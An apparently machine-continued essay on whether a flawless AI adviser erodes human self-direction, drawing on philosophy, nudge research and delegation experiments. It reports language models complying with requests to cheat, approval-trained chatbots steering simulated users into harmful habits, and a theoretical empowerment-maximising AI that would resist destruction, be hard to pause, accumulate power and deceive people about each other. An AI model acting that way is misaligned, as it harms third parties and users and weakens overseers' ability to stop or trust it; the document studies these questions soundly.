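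AI assistants have made the story popular again. *The Self-Determining Eye* reads it as a warning that people come to depend on good advice because the result is visibly better each time they accept it. *a market of whispering earrings* compares today's assistants to earrings on sale, and argues that only an earring that leaves its wearers more powerful when they take it off deserves trust. In 2026 a user of the assistant Claude described keeping a diary in conversation with it. Within a couple of months the user was finishing tasks put off for years, and wondered whether the help was like training wheels or whether judgement was a muscle that needed use. The user still decided what to be interested in, and Claude helped with getting started.

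Another reader, who takes stimulants for ADHD, defended the earring, arguing that nothing in the story suggests the wearers' goals change and that they go on leading recognisable human lives. If the neocortex has gone, their memories and personality must be running in the earring. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and on that view the wearer may have moved to better hardware. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan described a similar device, a jewel in the head that learns to mimic the brain and eventually replaces it.

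The defender also accused critics of valuing difficulty for its own sake. People hesitate and struggle because they evolved without access to perfect advice. Few would say that someone whose medication makes it easier to start work has betrayed their true self. People also pronounce words without consciously controlling each muscle they use.

Critics replied that Egan's jewel makes the decisions the brain would have made, while the earring makes better ones and so must reach them by a different process. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen let a computer pick his moves, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. The defender answered that medication also improves decisions, and that not everyone cares about the struggle.

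Medication is a poor comparison with the end of the story, because the patient still works out what to do and only finds it easier to act. But a change in how the wearer makes decisions doesn't show that the wearer is dead. People decide differently at 40 than they did at 20, and usually better, without having become someone else, though their improvement came from what they lived through in between, while the wearer's came from the earring. Alexander pressed this point on a commenter who didn't care who was living such a successful life, as long as somebody was. He asked whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived much the same life, only better.

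The dispute about whether the wearer survives matters less for judging direction than it seems to. If the earring has become the person, nobody else is deciding what they do, and the story describes a drastic kind of self-improvement, which is close to Alexander's own reading. If the earring is still a separate adviser, the wearer has at most a passive part in their own life. The defence may therefore show that the wearers' lives are good, but only on the assumption that nobody else directs them.

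### A gift of \$250 and a gift of a million

A director can also adjust results without giving advice. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose aim is for a person to make at least \$1,000,000. It forecasts that the person will earn \$999,750 if left alone, so it hands over \$250 and leaves.

On one view, the person earned 99.975% of the money. On another, their work made no difference, because if they had been going to slack off and earn nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given them the whole million. Now compare a second AI, which gives a flat \$1,000,000 whatever the person earns:

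| Person's own earnings | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| \$500,000 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,500,000 |
| \$999,750 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the \$250, yet it leaves the person more in charge, because each dollar they earn still adds a dollar to the total. The top-up works like a 100% tax on earnings up to the first million.

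Someone could object that the first AI has already gone, so if the person stopped working now, they would have only \$250. That is true once the AI has made the gift, but a reliable forecast would have included a decision to stop. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already filled a box according to what it expects someone to choose. Philosophers disagree about whether that person should choose as though the contents depended on the choice.

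Yudkowsky accepts that how much a gift constrains someone can depend on the giver's reasoning, which seems an odd thing to care about. Suppose an AI gave the flat million because it wanted the person to end up with exactly \$1,999,750. The gift and the result would be the same as before, but the AI would now be fixing the person's future as tightly as the one that gave \$250. A commenter suggests a plainer version, in which what matters is what the helper would have done if the person had worked more or less hard. This removes much of the oddity. Parents who would pay off any debt their child ran up have changed the consequences of borrowing for the child, even if the child never borrows.

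Yudkowsky doesn't think being in control matters everywhere. Someone trying to cure cancer should want it cured, whoever does it. He also distinguishes losing control from ceasing to make an effort, which happens when people believe that help will always come, as with some heirs to large trust funds. A director could get people to make an effort again by lying about how reliable its help was. But they would then only believe they were steering their own lives, when they want to actually do so.

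He proposes giving people a world with better rules and otherwise leaving them alone. People pray to gods for exceptions, but they know that gravity makes none, so they learn how it works and use that knowledge to build aeroplanes. Courts follow precedent for a similar reason. A later judge may know more than an earlier one, but people can't sign contracts or make plans unless they can predict how a court will rule. A director that followed this proposal would set general rules, as a good legislator does, and would never make individual choices for people, such as what to eat for breakfast.

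One commenter doubted that the improved rules could be simple enough for people to plan around. Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems are already too complex for this, since no one can know all the regulations. Perfect foresight creates a worse problem, because a director that could predict how every life would go under each possible set of rules might pick the set that produced the lives it wanted. That would be the \$250 gift on a larger scale. To avoid this, the director would have to choose rules for general reasons, such as making disease rarer, and ignore much of what it knew about individuals.

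### What choosing is good for

Yudkowsky treats the wish to steer one's own life as basic, but choosing may matter for several reasons. It may help people find out what is good for them, it may develop their abilities, or it may itself be part of a good life. A perfect director would threaten some of these benefits much more than others.

Mill appeals to discovery in *On Liberty*. He says that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and he wanted people to try different ways of living so that everyone could see which were worth adopting. This is a powerful argument against interference by real governments and neighbours. It has almost no force against the earring, which knows what its wearer wants for breakfast before the wearer does. Experiments in living would also be unnecessary for someone who already had the results of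 them all.

Part of the argument still holds when neither option is better, as may be true of a choice between law and the clarinet. A commenter on frontpage goes further and says that people form their values by trying things and regretting some of them, so a person who never regretted anything would never form values of their own. This is a good reason not to give the earring to a child, but a weaker reason to keep it from a 60-year-old who has already made and regretted many choices.

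Mill's better-known argument is that people develop by making their own choices. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life for him, he says, needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. Someone who chooses his own plan has to observe, foresee, gather evidence and decide, and then needs the self-control to keep to his decision. Mill thought that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He quotes and adopts Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that the end of man is the "harmonious development of his powers". He also considers a person whom others have guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, and asks what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

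The atrophied brains in Alexander's story illustrate Mill's worry, but a good enough director could prevent the damage. If people benefit from practice in deciding, a perfect director would leave them enough decisions to practise on, as a driving instructor does. Suppose the earring set its wearers an hour of hard puzzles every morning and chose everything else for them, and the priests then found healthy brains. Anyone who still objected to the earring would have to care about something besides the state of the brain.

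Mill could answer that puzzles exercise only some of a person's abilities. Moral judgement and self-control develop through decisions that matter, so the director would have to leave people some serious decisions and let some of them go badly. But if good judgement is valuable only because it leads to good decisions, people with a perfect director would have little need for it. Mill's answer therefore works only if using good judgement is worth something apart from the results.

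Joseph Raz and Thomas Hurka both held that choosing for oneself has value apart from its results. Raz thought that an autonomous person is partly the author of his own life, which requires the ability to choose, an adequate range of options and freedom from manipulation. Hurka compared someone who picks one of ten good options with someone who had only that option. Both do the same thing, but the person with ten options has also turned down nine others, and so is responsible for more of how their life went. Mill sometimes agrees, as when he says that a person's own way of living is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself.

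A director can't supply this good by choosing well, any more than a friend can get fit on someone's behalf. So on this explanation, unlike the other two, there is something that even a perfect director cannot replace. Some choices may still not be worth keeping, because choosing would be one good among several and could be outweighed. Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good. He could therefore see little loss in a director that removed the worthless options and left the person to choose among the rest, which could still include all nine of Hurka's rejected alternatives.

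A defender of the earring might suspect that people value choosing only because they have never lived without it. Psychologists and philosophers have tested a similar suspicion about another thought experiment, in which people give up reality for pleasure.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that gives people any experiences they want while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They choose two years of experiences from a large library, forget choosing them, and come out afterwards to choose the next set. Nozick thinks we would refuse because we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make. Many philosophers took this as a decisive refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad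 for the person living it.

Most people do refuse, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, continues a line of argument that began with his experiments of 2010, in which he told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* collects results from this and other studies:

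| Scenario | Share choosing reality, or refusing the pill |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| A shorter version of it (Hindriks and Douven) | 71% |
| A pill in place of the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 47% |
| Already in a machine, with a prison cell outside (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Already in a machine, with life as a rich artist in Monaco outside (De Brigard) | about 50% |
| A stranger who has already spent half their life in a machine (Weijers) | 45% |
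| Two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, one of them real (Rowland) | over 90% |

The encyclopedia gives the 13% without identifying the version it comes from. It fits the prison version, since *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) reports that people given that version chose the machine almost unanimously. De Brigard gave each version to only 24 students, so 13% is three people. Few would leave a pleasant life for a maximum-security prison, however much they cared about reality. The even split over Monaco is more informative, because that life was real and sounded wonderful.

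De Brigard and Weijers explain these answers by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Basil Smith suggests that people may instead want to keep their existing relationships, which could be rational. *Experience machine experiments* set out to examine this explanation. In Weijers's scenario, a philosopher who leaves the machine finds that most friends and family don't exist outside it.

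Weijers later separated some of the causes. Cutting distractions from Nozick's wording raised acceptance of the experience machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger raised it by another 12, and adding that the stranger had already spent half their life in a machine raised it by 12 more. Attachment to the status quo seems to matter, but it accounts directly for less than a third of the 40-point increase. Its share could be larger, because choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their present lives.

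Many people also struggle to accept the terms of the thought experiment. About a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's study ignored some part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. Rowland's comparison doesn't involve leaving a familiar life, but people couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, so it can't show how many thought reality made a difference. The surveys weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't show that only pleasure matters.

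They are much less informative about direction. The earring directs its wearers, but their children and careers are real, and nobody deceives them about either. People in a simulated world could live under an illusion and still make their own decisions. Nozick's machine even leaves people more control than the earring in one respect, because they come out every two years to plan the next two, while the earring's wearers give up the planning too.

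Nozick also imagined two machines that come closer to directing our lives than the experience machine does. A transformation machine would make us any sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced. Because the results would be real, most of the complaints about the experience machine would not apply. He still found these machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". In 1989 he added that people on the experience machine would make no choices, and that actually and freely choosing is part of what we want to be real.

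To test attitudes to direction, a survey would have to hold reality fixed. It could tell people that a flawless adviser had secretly prompted every decision they had made, that their friends and achievements were real, and that they could switch the adviser off and make slightly worse decisions from now on. If most people kept the adviser, that would support the suspicion that we value choosing mainly out of habit. Existing results give some reason to expect that answers would be more divided than if people were simply offered the earring.

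### A director who leaves choices alone

The hardest reply to answer is that a perfect director would already have taken these objections into account. If a person wants to make certain choices themselves, or is better off doing so, then the best advice is to make them. One of the first commenters on Alexander's story gave the example of someone who wants to solve a Sudoku by their own reasoning. Telling them the numbers wouldn't give them what they want. Readers on frontpage had the same argument about crosswords, and one said the earring wouldn't give the answers if the wearer's goal was to solve the puzzle themselves.

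We can work out what this implies. Suppose that making a choice oneself has some value, and that a person who does so also loses something, on average, by choosing worse than the director would:

| Choice | Value of making it oneself | Expected loss from choosing worse |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a Sudoku | 5 | 1 |
| Picking a career | 30 | 20 |
| Picking an antibiotic | 1 | 60 |

If we score full direction as 0, leaving all three choices to the person scores $4 + 10 - 59 = -45$. Directing only the antibiotic choice and leaving the Sudoku and the career to the person scores 14, which is better than either extreme. A director that maximised this total would be perfectly coherent, but it would not direct every choice. The reply therefore defends the perfect director by having it direct fewer choices. It also implies that full direction would be a mistake for anyone who has enough reason to value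 choosing, and the earring's first piece of advice may mean this.

The sum obscures how hard it is to say what leaving a choice to someone requires. Suppose the director lets a woman choose her own career only because it foresees that she will choose well, and would have stepped in otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if someone else was ready to make them do it, as long as that person never intervened. On his view, she may be fully responsible for her choice. By the test in *Free to Optimize*, though, she hasn't steered anything, because she would have ended up in a good career whatever she was inclined to choose. Hurka's argument seems to require more than responsibility in Frankfurt's sense, since she can hardly take credit for turning down nine careers the director would never have let her enter. The director can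 give her the choice in this fuller sense only if it is willing to let the choice go badly.

A director could also determine what people do while leaving every choice to them. Another early commenter on Scott Alexander's story imagined glasses that change how things look and taste according to their consequences. Salad tastes amazing, dishonest salesmen look dishonest, and people who would make good partners look especially beautiful. The wearers set the strength with a knob and never hear a command, so every decision feels like their own. At a low setting, the effect resembles good eyesight. At the highest setting, the glasses almost entirely determine the choice before the wearer starts to decide. Raz's requirement of independence may rule out the highest setting, but it would be hard to say at which setting the glasses begin to violate it.

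The reply also depends on whether choosing matters only because people want it. After a thousand perfect breakfasts, someone may stop wanting to choose breakfast, and later stop wanting to choose anything. A director that counted only present wishes would then have removed its only reason for holding back, and could take over completely. If choosing matters only to those who want it, the contented wearer has lost nothing. But Nozick thought that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. If the same is true of choosing, the director should keep leaving choices to people who would gladly give them up, even though many of them would find this irritating.

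The person could decide this in advance, while they still have a view. A third commenter proposed wearing the earring for a day or two each week and doing what it said, but taking it off for a month if it ever gave an instruction with no plausible reason behind it. The commenter wondered whether the earring would still begin by telling someone with this policy to take it off, and said they would take it off if it did.

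## What happens when people are steered or delegate their choices

No experiment has tested a director that is always right, like the whispering earring, because none exists. But governments steer people with letters and default settings, and people hand decisions to one another and to machines every day. Researchers have measured how well the steering works and what people gain or lose by delegating.

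### How far nudges move people

In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, with about 2.1 million participants. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (corrected from 0.45). If the outcome follows a bell curve, this means the average nudged person does better than about 67% of people who weren't nudged, where 50% would mean no effect. Rearranging the options worked better than describing them differently or reminding people of their intentions, and nudges changed food choices the most.

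Published studies can exaggerate an effect because results that show no effect often go unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* by averaging over several models of how results go missing. Because some studies reported several results, the researchers also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study.

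| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Describing the options differently | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rearranging the options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Helping people keep to their intentions | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread, because the data don't show that nudges fail. For nudges as a whole, the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. But for nudges that only describe the options, the evidence favours a zero average by about 34 to 1. Effects also vary a good deal, so some nudges may work even if the average one does nothing.

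A second reanalysis, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), put the corrected average at −0.01. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that researchers found many negative effects and never published them. We can't tell from the data whether that happened or whether most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot, in which case there were never many negative effects to leave unpublished.

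Replication Index also calculates that, on the critics' own models, the nudges that truly push people in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44. These figures mostly reflect how much nudges differ from one another, because the positive effects alone can have a large average even when the overall average is zero. For example, if effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half averages about 0.40. A cafeteria manager who can't tell in advance which nudges will work should still expect the overall average.

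An average over such different studies may not mean much. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished their plates, so their scores bunched at the maximum, and dividing by this small spread inflated the result. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averages of this kind are often meaningless because they combine results that aren't comparable.

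A better way to deal with missing results is to study a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for public agencies. In one trial, the government sent a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. Across 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

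Much of the difference comes from the size of the trials. According to a 2020 version of the paper, the typical academic trial had 484 people for each nudge and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The nudge units' trials typically had about 10,000 and could detect effects of 0.8 points. A small trial has to find a large effect to get a publishable result, and some large effects are luck. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the agencies mostly wrote to them.

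An effect of 1.4 percentage points means that for every 1,000 people who got a letter, about 14 did something they would not have done otherwise. This can be well worth the price of a letter, but it is far from directing people's choices. The figure probably understates what governments could do, because DellaVigna and Linos left out changes to the default option. These tend to have larger effects, but the nudge units had tried them in only one trial.

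The widest review, *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It pooled 269 earlier reviews covering nudges, financial incentives and training in decision-making. The average effect was 0.173 standard deviations before correction and 0.063 after. The corrected effect is small but clearly above zero, and the effects again varied widely.

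*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that nudges work just as well when people know about them, but that their success depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If so, most nudges are more like road signs than commands. This doesn't settle whether officials should steer people, but it suggests that they can't use nudges such as letters to give people new aims.

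A chatbot that knows its user and can answer objections might influence someone's choices more than a letter would. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on user approval, the chatbots learned to talk hesitant users into harmful habits, but those users were simulated.

### What people will pay to decide for themselves

If choosing has value apart from its results, people should be willing to give something up for it. But people usually expect to choose better for themselves than someone else would, so they may want to decide only because they want a good result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz found a way to separate valuing the choice itself from wanting a good result.

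In their experiment, a principal can make a decision or delegate it to an agent. Whoever decides picks one of two projects and chooses how much effort to make. Effort costs money and determines the chance of success, and each player does at least as well from one project as from the other. The principal states the least effort she would accept from the agent, and she keeps the decision if the agent offers less. This minimum is the effort at which she considers delegating as good as deciding herself.

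In a paper with the same main title, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) give a worked example. A principal who keeps the decision has a 60% chance of 144 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 112. She will accept an agent whose effort gives the project a 40% chance of success, which would bring her 140 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails, an average of 116. She would turn down an agent who offered a 35% chance, even though he would bring her 114 points on average, so she gives up an average of two points to keep control.

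Principals might also set a high minimum because they dislike risk, so in the second half of the experiment they saw the same two gambles with nobody to delegate to, and named the sure sum they would accept in place of each. On average, they named a sum 16.7% higher for the gamble matching the least acceptable delegation than for the one matching keeping control. When Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 principals, the difference was 17.0%.

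Pairs of people also played the principal together. Pairs averaged 17.6%, but the 21 pairs who got on well averaged 8.6% and the 9 who didn't averaged 38.7%. Perhaps people are less willing to give up a decision they have had to fight over, though nine pairs are too few to be confident. The experiment is also complicated, and its results depend on whether people who set a minimum effort in one part understood it well enough for their answers in the other part to be comparable.

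Freundt, Herz and Kopp use a simpler method in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They asked 1,422 people online to make ten choices between gambles, and adjusted the prizes until each person seemed to like two gambles equally. They then asked how much the person would pay to choose between these two instead of having someone else choose. As the two gambles were equally good to that person, choosing brought no better result.

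| Willingness to pay to choose | Share of people | Average amount, as a share of the gamble's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

This comes closest to testing a perfect director, because the other person could hardly make a mistake. Just over half of the participants would still have paid to keep the choice, which counts against the idea that people want control only because they distrust whoever would have it instead. But more than a quarter would have paid to give it up, so neither directing everyone nor requiring everyone to choose for themselves would respect the wishes of both groups.

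People's answers could come from mistakes in finding the two equal gambles. Freundt and colleagues checked this by looking only at the half of the sample whose choices were highly consistent. The average payment barely changed, at 5.6% of the expected value compared with 5.0% for the whole sample. In another version, where a coin would decide instead of a person, the average payment fell by half, so people may have been paying partly to avoid having another person decide for them. People might respond to a machine that gave advice as they did to the person or as they did to the coin.

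The main limitation is that choosing between gambles doesn't change who a person is, whereas people may care about choosing a career or a spouse for reasons that don't apply to gambles. The amounts people would pay were also unrelated to their answers on standard questionnaires about feeling free and in control of their lives. The experiment therefore measures a preference for choosing, and it can't settle Raz's and Hurka's claim that choosing makes a life go better.

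### Telling a machine what to achieve

Someone who delegates has to give instructions, and the form of the instructions can change what they ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people rolled a die in private and reported the number. They earned as many cents as the number they reported, so they could gain by lying. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported ten rolls themselves. Others told a machine what to report by writing a rule for each number, picking one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

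| Who reports, and how | Share who were honest | Honest settings available |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | |
| Machine, following rules | about 75% | One rule for each number |
| Machine, learning from examples | about 50% | 1 of 3 |
| Machine, given a goal | about 15% | 1 of 7 |

Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" must know they are asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The dial is also the closest of the three to optimising as engineers understand it.

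The right-hand column warrants some caution, because a participant who set the dial at random would have been honest one time in seven, or 14%, which is almost exactly the result. Turning the dial one notch from full accuracy also counted as partial cheating, while a person writing rules had to spell out a lie. This counting rule may make the gap look larger than it is, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the results held when the researchers used the reported numbers themselves as the measure. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were very similar.

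In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. But when told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to follow instructions, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Firmly worded bans on cheating in the specific task were the most effective way to prevent it, but someone would have to write one for every task.

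A human assistant can therefore protect third parties from an employer, which these machines did not do. Wolff thought that people who obey remain responsible for what they do. If an obedient machine replaces them, nobody between the instruction and the act is likely to object.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. A plausible reason is that a player who programs an agent has to commit to a plan before the others give them an excuse to hold back. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could secretly let a language model decide for them in games with other people, and did so about 41%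 of the time. Contrary to the study's prediction, this didn't measurably lower everyone's earnings, and it made the decision easier for the people who delegated.

### Delegating personal decisions to a chatbot

Many people ask chatbots about their relationships. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, without reading the conversations themselves. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

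On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone cares about a forest but has no time to write to the council about a plan to clear it. They ask an AI for a draft and send it, though it doesn't express what they think. Their beliefs and values are intact, but they are disempowered to some extent because the letter they sent doesn't fit those values.

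Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, potential for badly distorting someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 of those studied. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users had the chatbot write every message to a romantic partner, choose the emojis and set how many hours to wait before replying, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few people later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

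These figures mostly describe the risk of harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did next or what they valued beforehand. Only some conversations contained evidence that the harm had happened. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have done with advice from a friend.

Among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were leaving ratings. The approval is awkward for developers because they still rely heavily on human feedback in training, alongside written specifications and constitutions, and a model that learns from approval may learn to take over users' decisions. But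 the ratings may also reflect a real wish to defer, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and such a wish seems fairly common, judging by the people who paid to avoid choosing between two gambles.

Mill worried that people who don't choose lose the ability to. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. The loss matters if the person needs the skill to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on it. This is a sensible test, and under it losing the ability to write to one's partner matters, unlike losing the ability to navigate. The study couldn't show whether users do lose such skills, because it looked at conversations one at a time and skills fade over months.

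### A machine that maximises human power

If approval is a bad guide, a designer could give a machine the aim of keeping people able to get what they want, whatever that is. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work out such an objective. The machine doesn't try to learn a person's goals. It considers a wide range of goals the person might have, and estimates for each one the chance $C_g$ that they would attain it if they tried, counting distant success for less. The person's power is then

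$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Leaving delays aside, this gives:

| What the person can do | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Attain either of 2 goals for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Attain any of 4 goals for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Attain any of 4 goals with a 50% chance | 1 | 0 bits |

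The machine combines people's power in a way that favours those with the least. On one setting of the formula, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while one person with 1 bit and another with 3 have a combined score of about 0.68. On this setting, no gain to the stronger person can make up for taking the weaker person's last bit.

The machine maximises this score "softly". The more power an action leaves people, the more likely the machine is to take it, but it doesn't always take the highest-scoring action. On one setting, an action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely to be chosen. This limits the damage if the measure misses something that matters, as does the quantiliser's method of picking at random from the better actions.

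Heitzig and Potham prove that in simple models such a machine would behave rather like a good assistant. It would offer people a limited number of options, since they make more mistakes when they have more. With $\zeta = 2$, it would give about six options to someone whose choices have a reliability of $\beta = 2$ in the noisy-choice model, and about nineteen to someone with $\beta = 3$. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it would typically ask them to confirm once and then obey. It would also make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

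This approach avoids having to infer a person's objective from their behaviour, but the machine still needs a model of what people would do if they had a given goal. Armstrong and Mindermann called this model the planner, and showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal it either. If the model wrongly treated people as very bad at pursuing their goals, the machine would misjudge which options were useful to them.

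Some of the side effects are worrying. The machine would usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good. It would usually let them pause it, unless it expected them to pause it too often or its help was too valuable, so the most useful machines would be the hardest to stop. It might gain more power than the people it served, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. It might also deceive people about one another. If cooperating would help everyone reach their goals, but each person expected the others to cheat, the machine would have a reason to tell them all that the others were trustworthy.

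Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power overall. That is hard to accept for the deception, because people with false beliefs about their neighbours have lost power under the definition Sharma and colleagues use, however many goals they can now reach. Heitzig and Potham do suggest a penalty for leaving people with beliefs that differ from the machine's.

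A person could also score well while depending on the machine for everything, because the measure counts whatever they can attain with its help. To discourage this, the designer could make the machine assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random, or even to reduce people's power. The machine would then have a reason to ensure that people could manage without it. The method is still theoretical, and the planned tests have yet to show how such a machine would treat real people.
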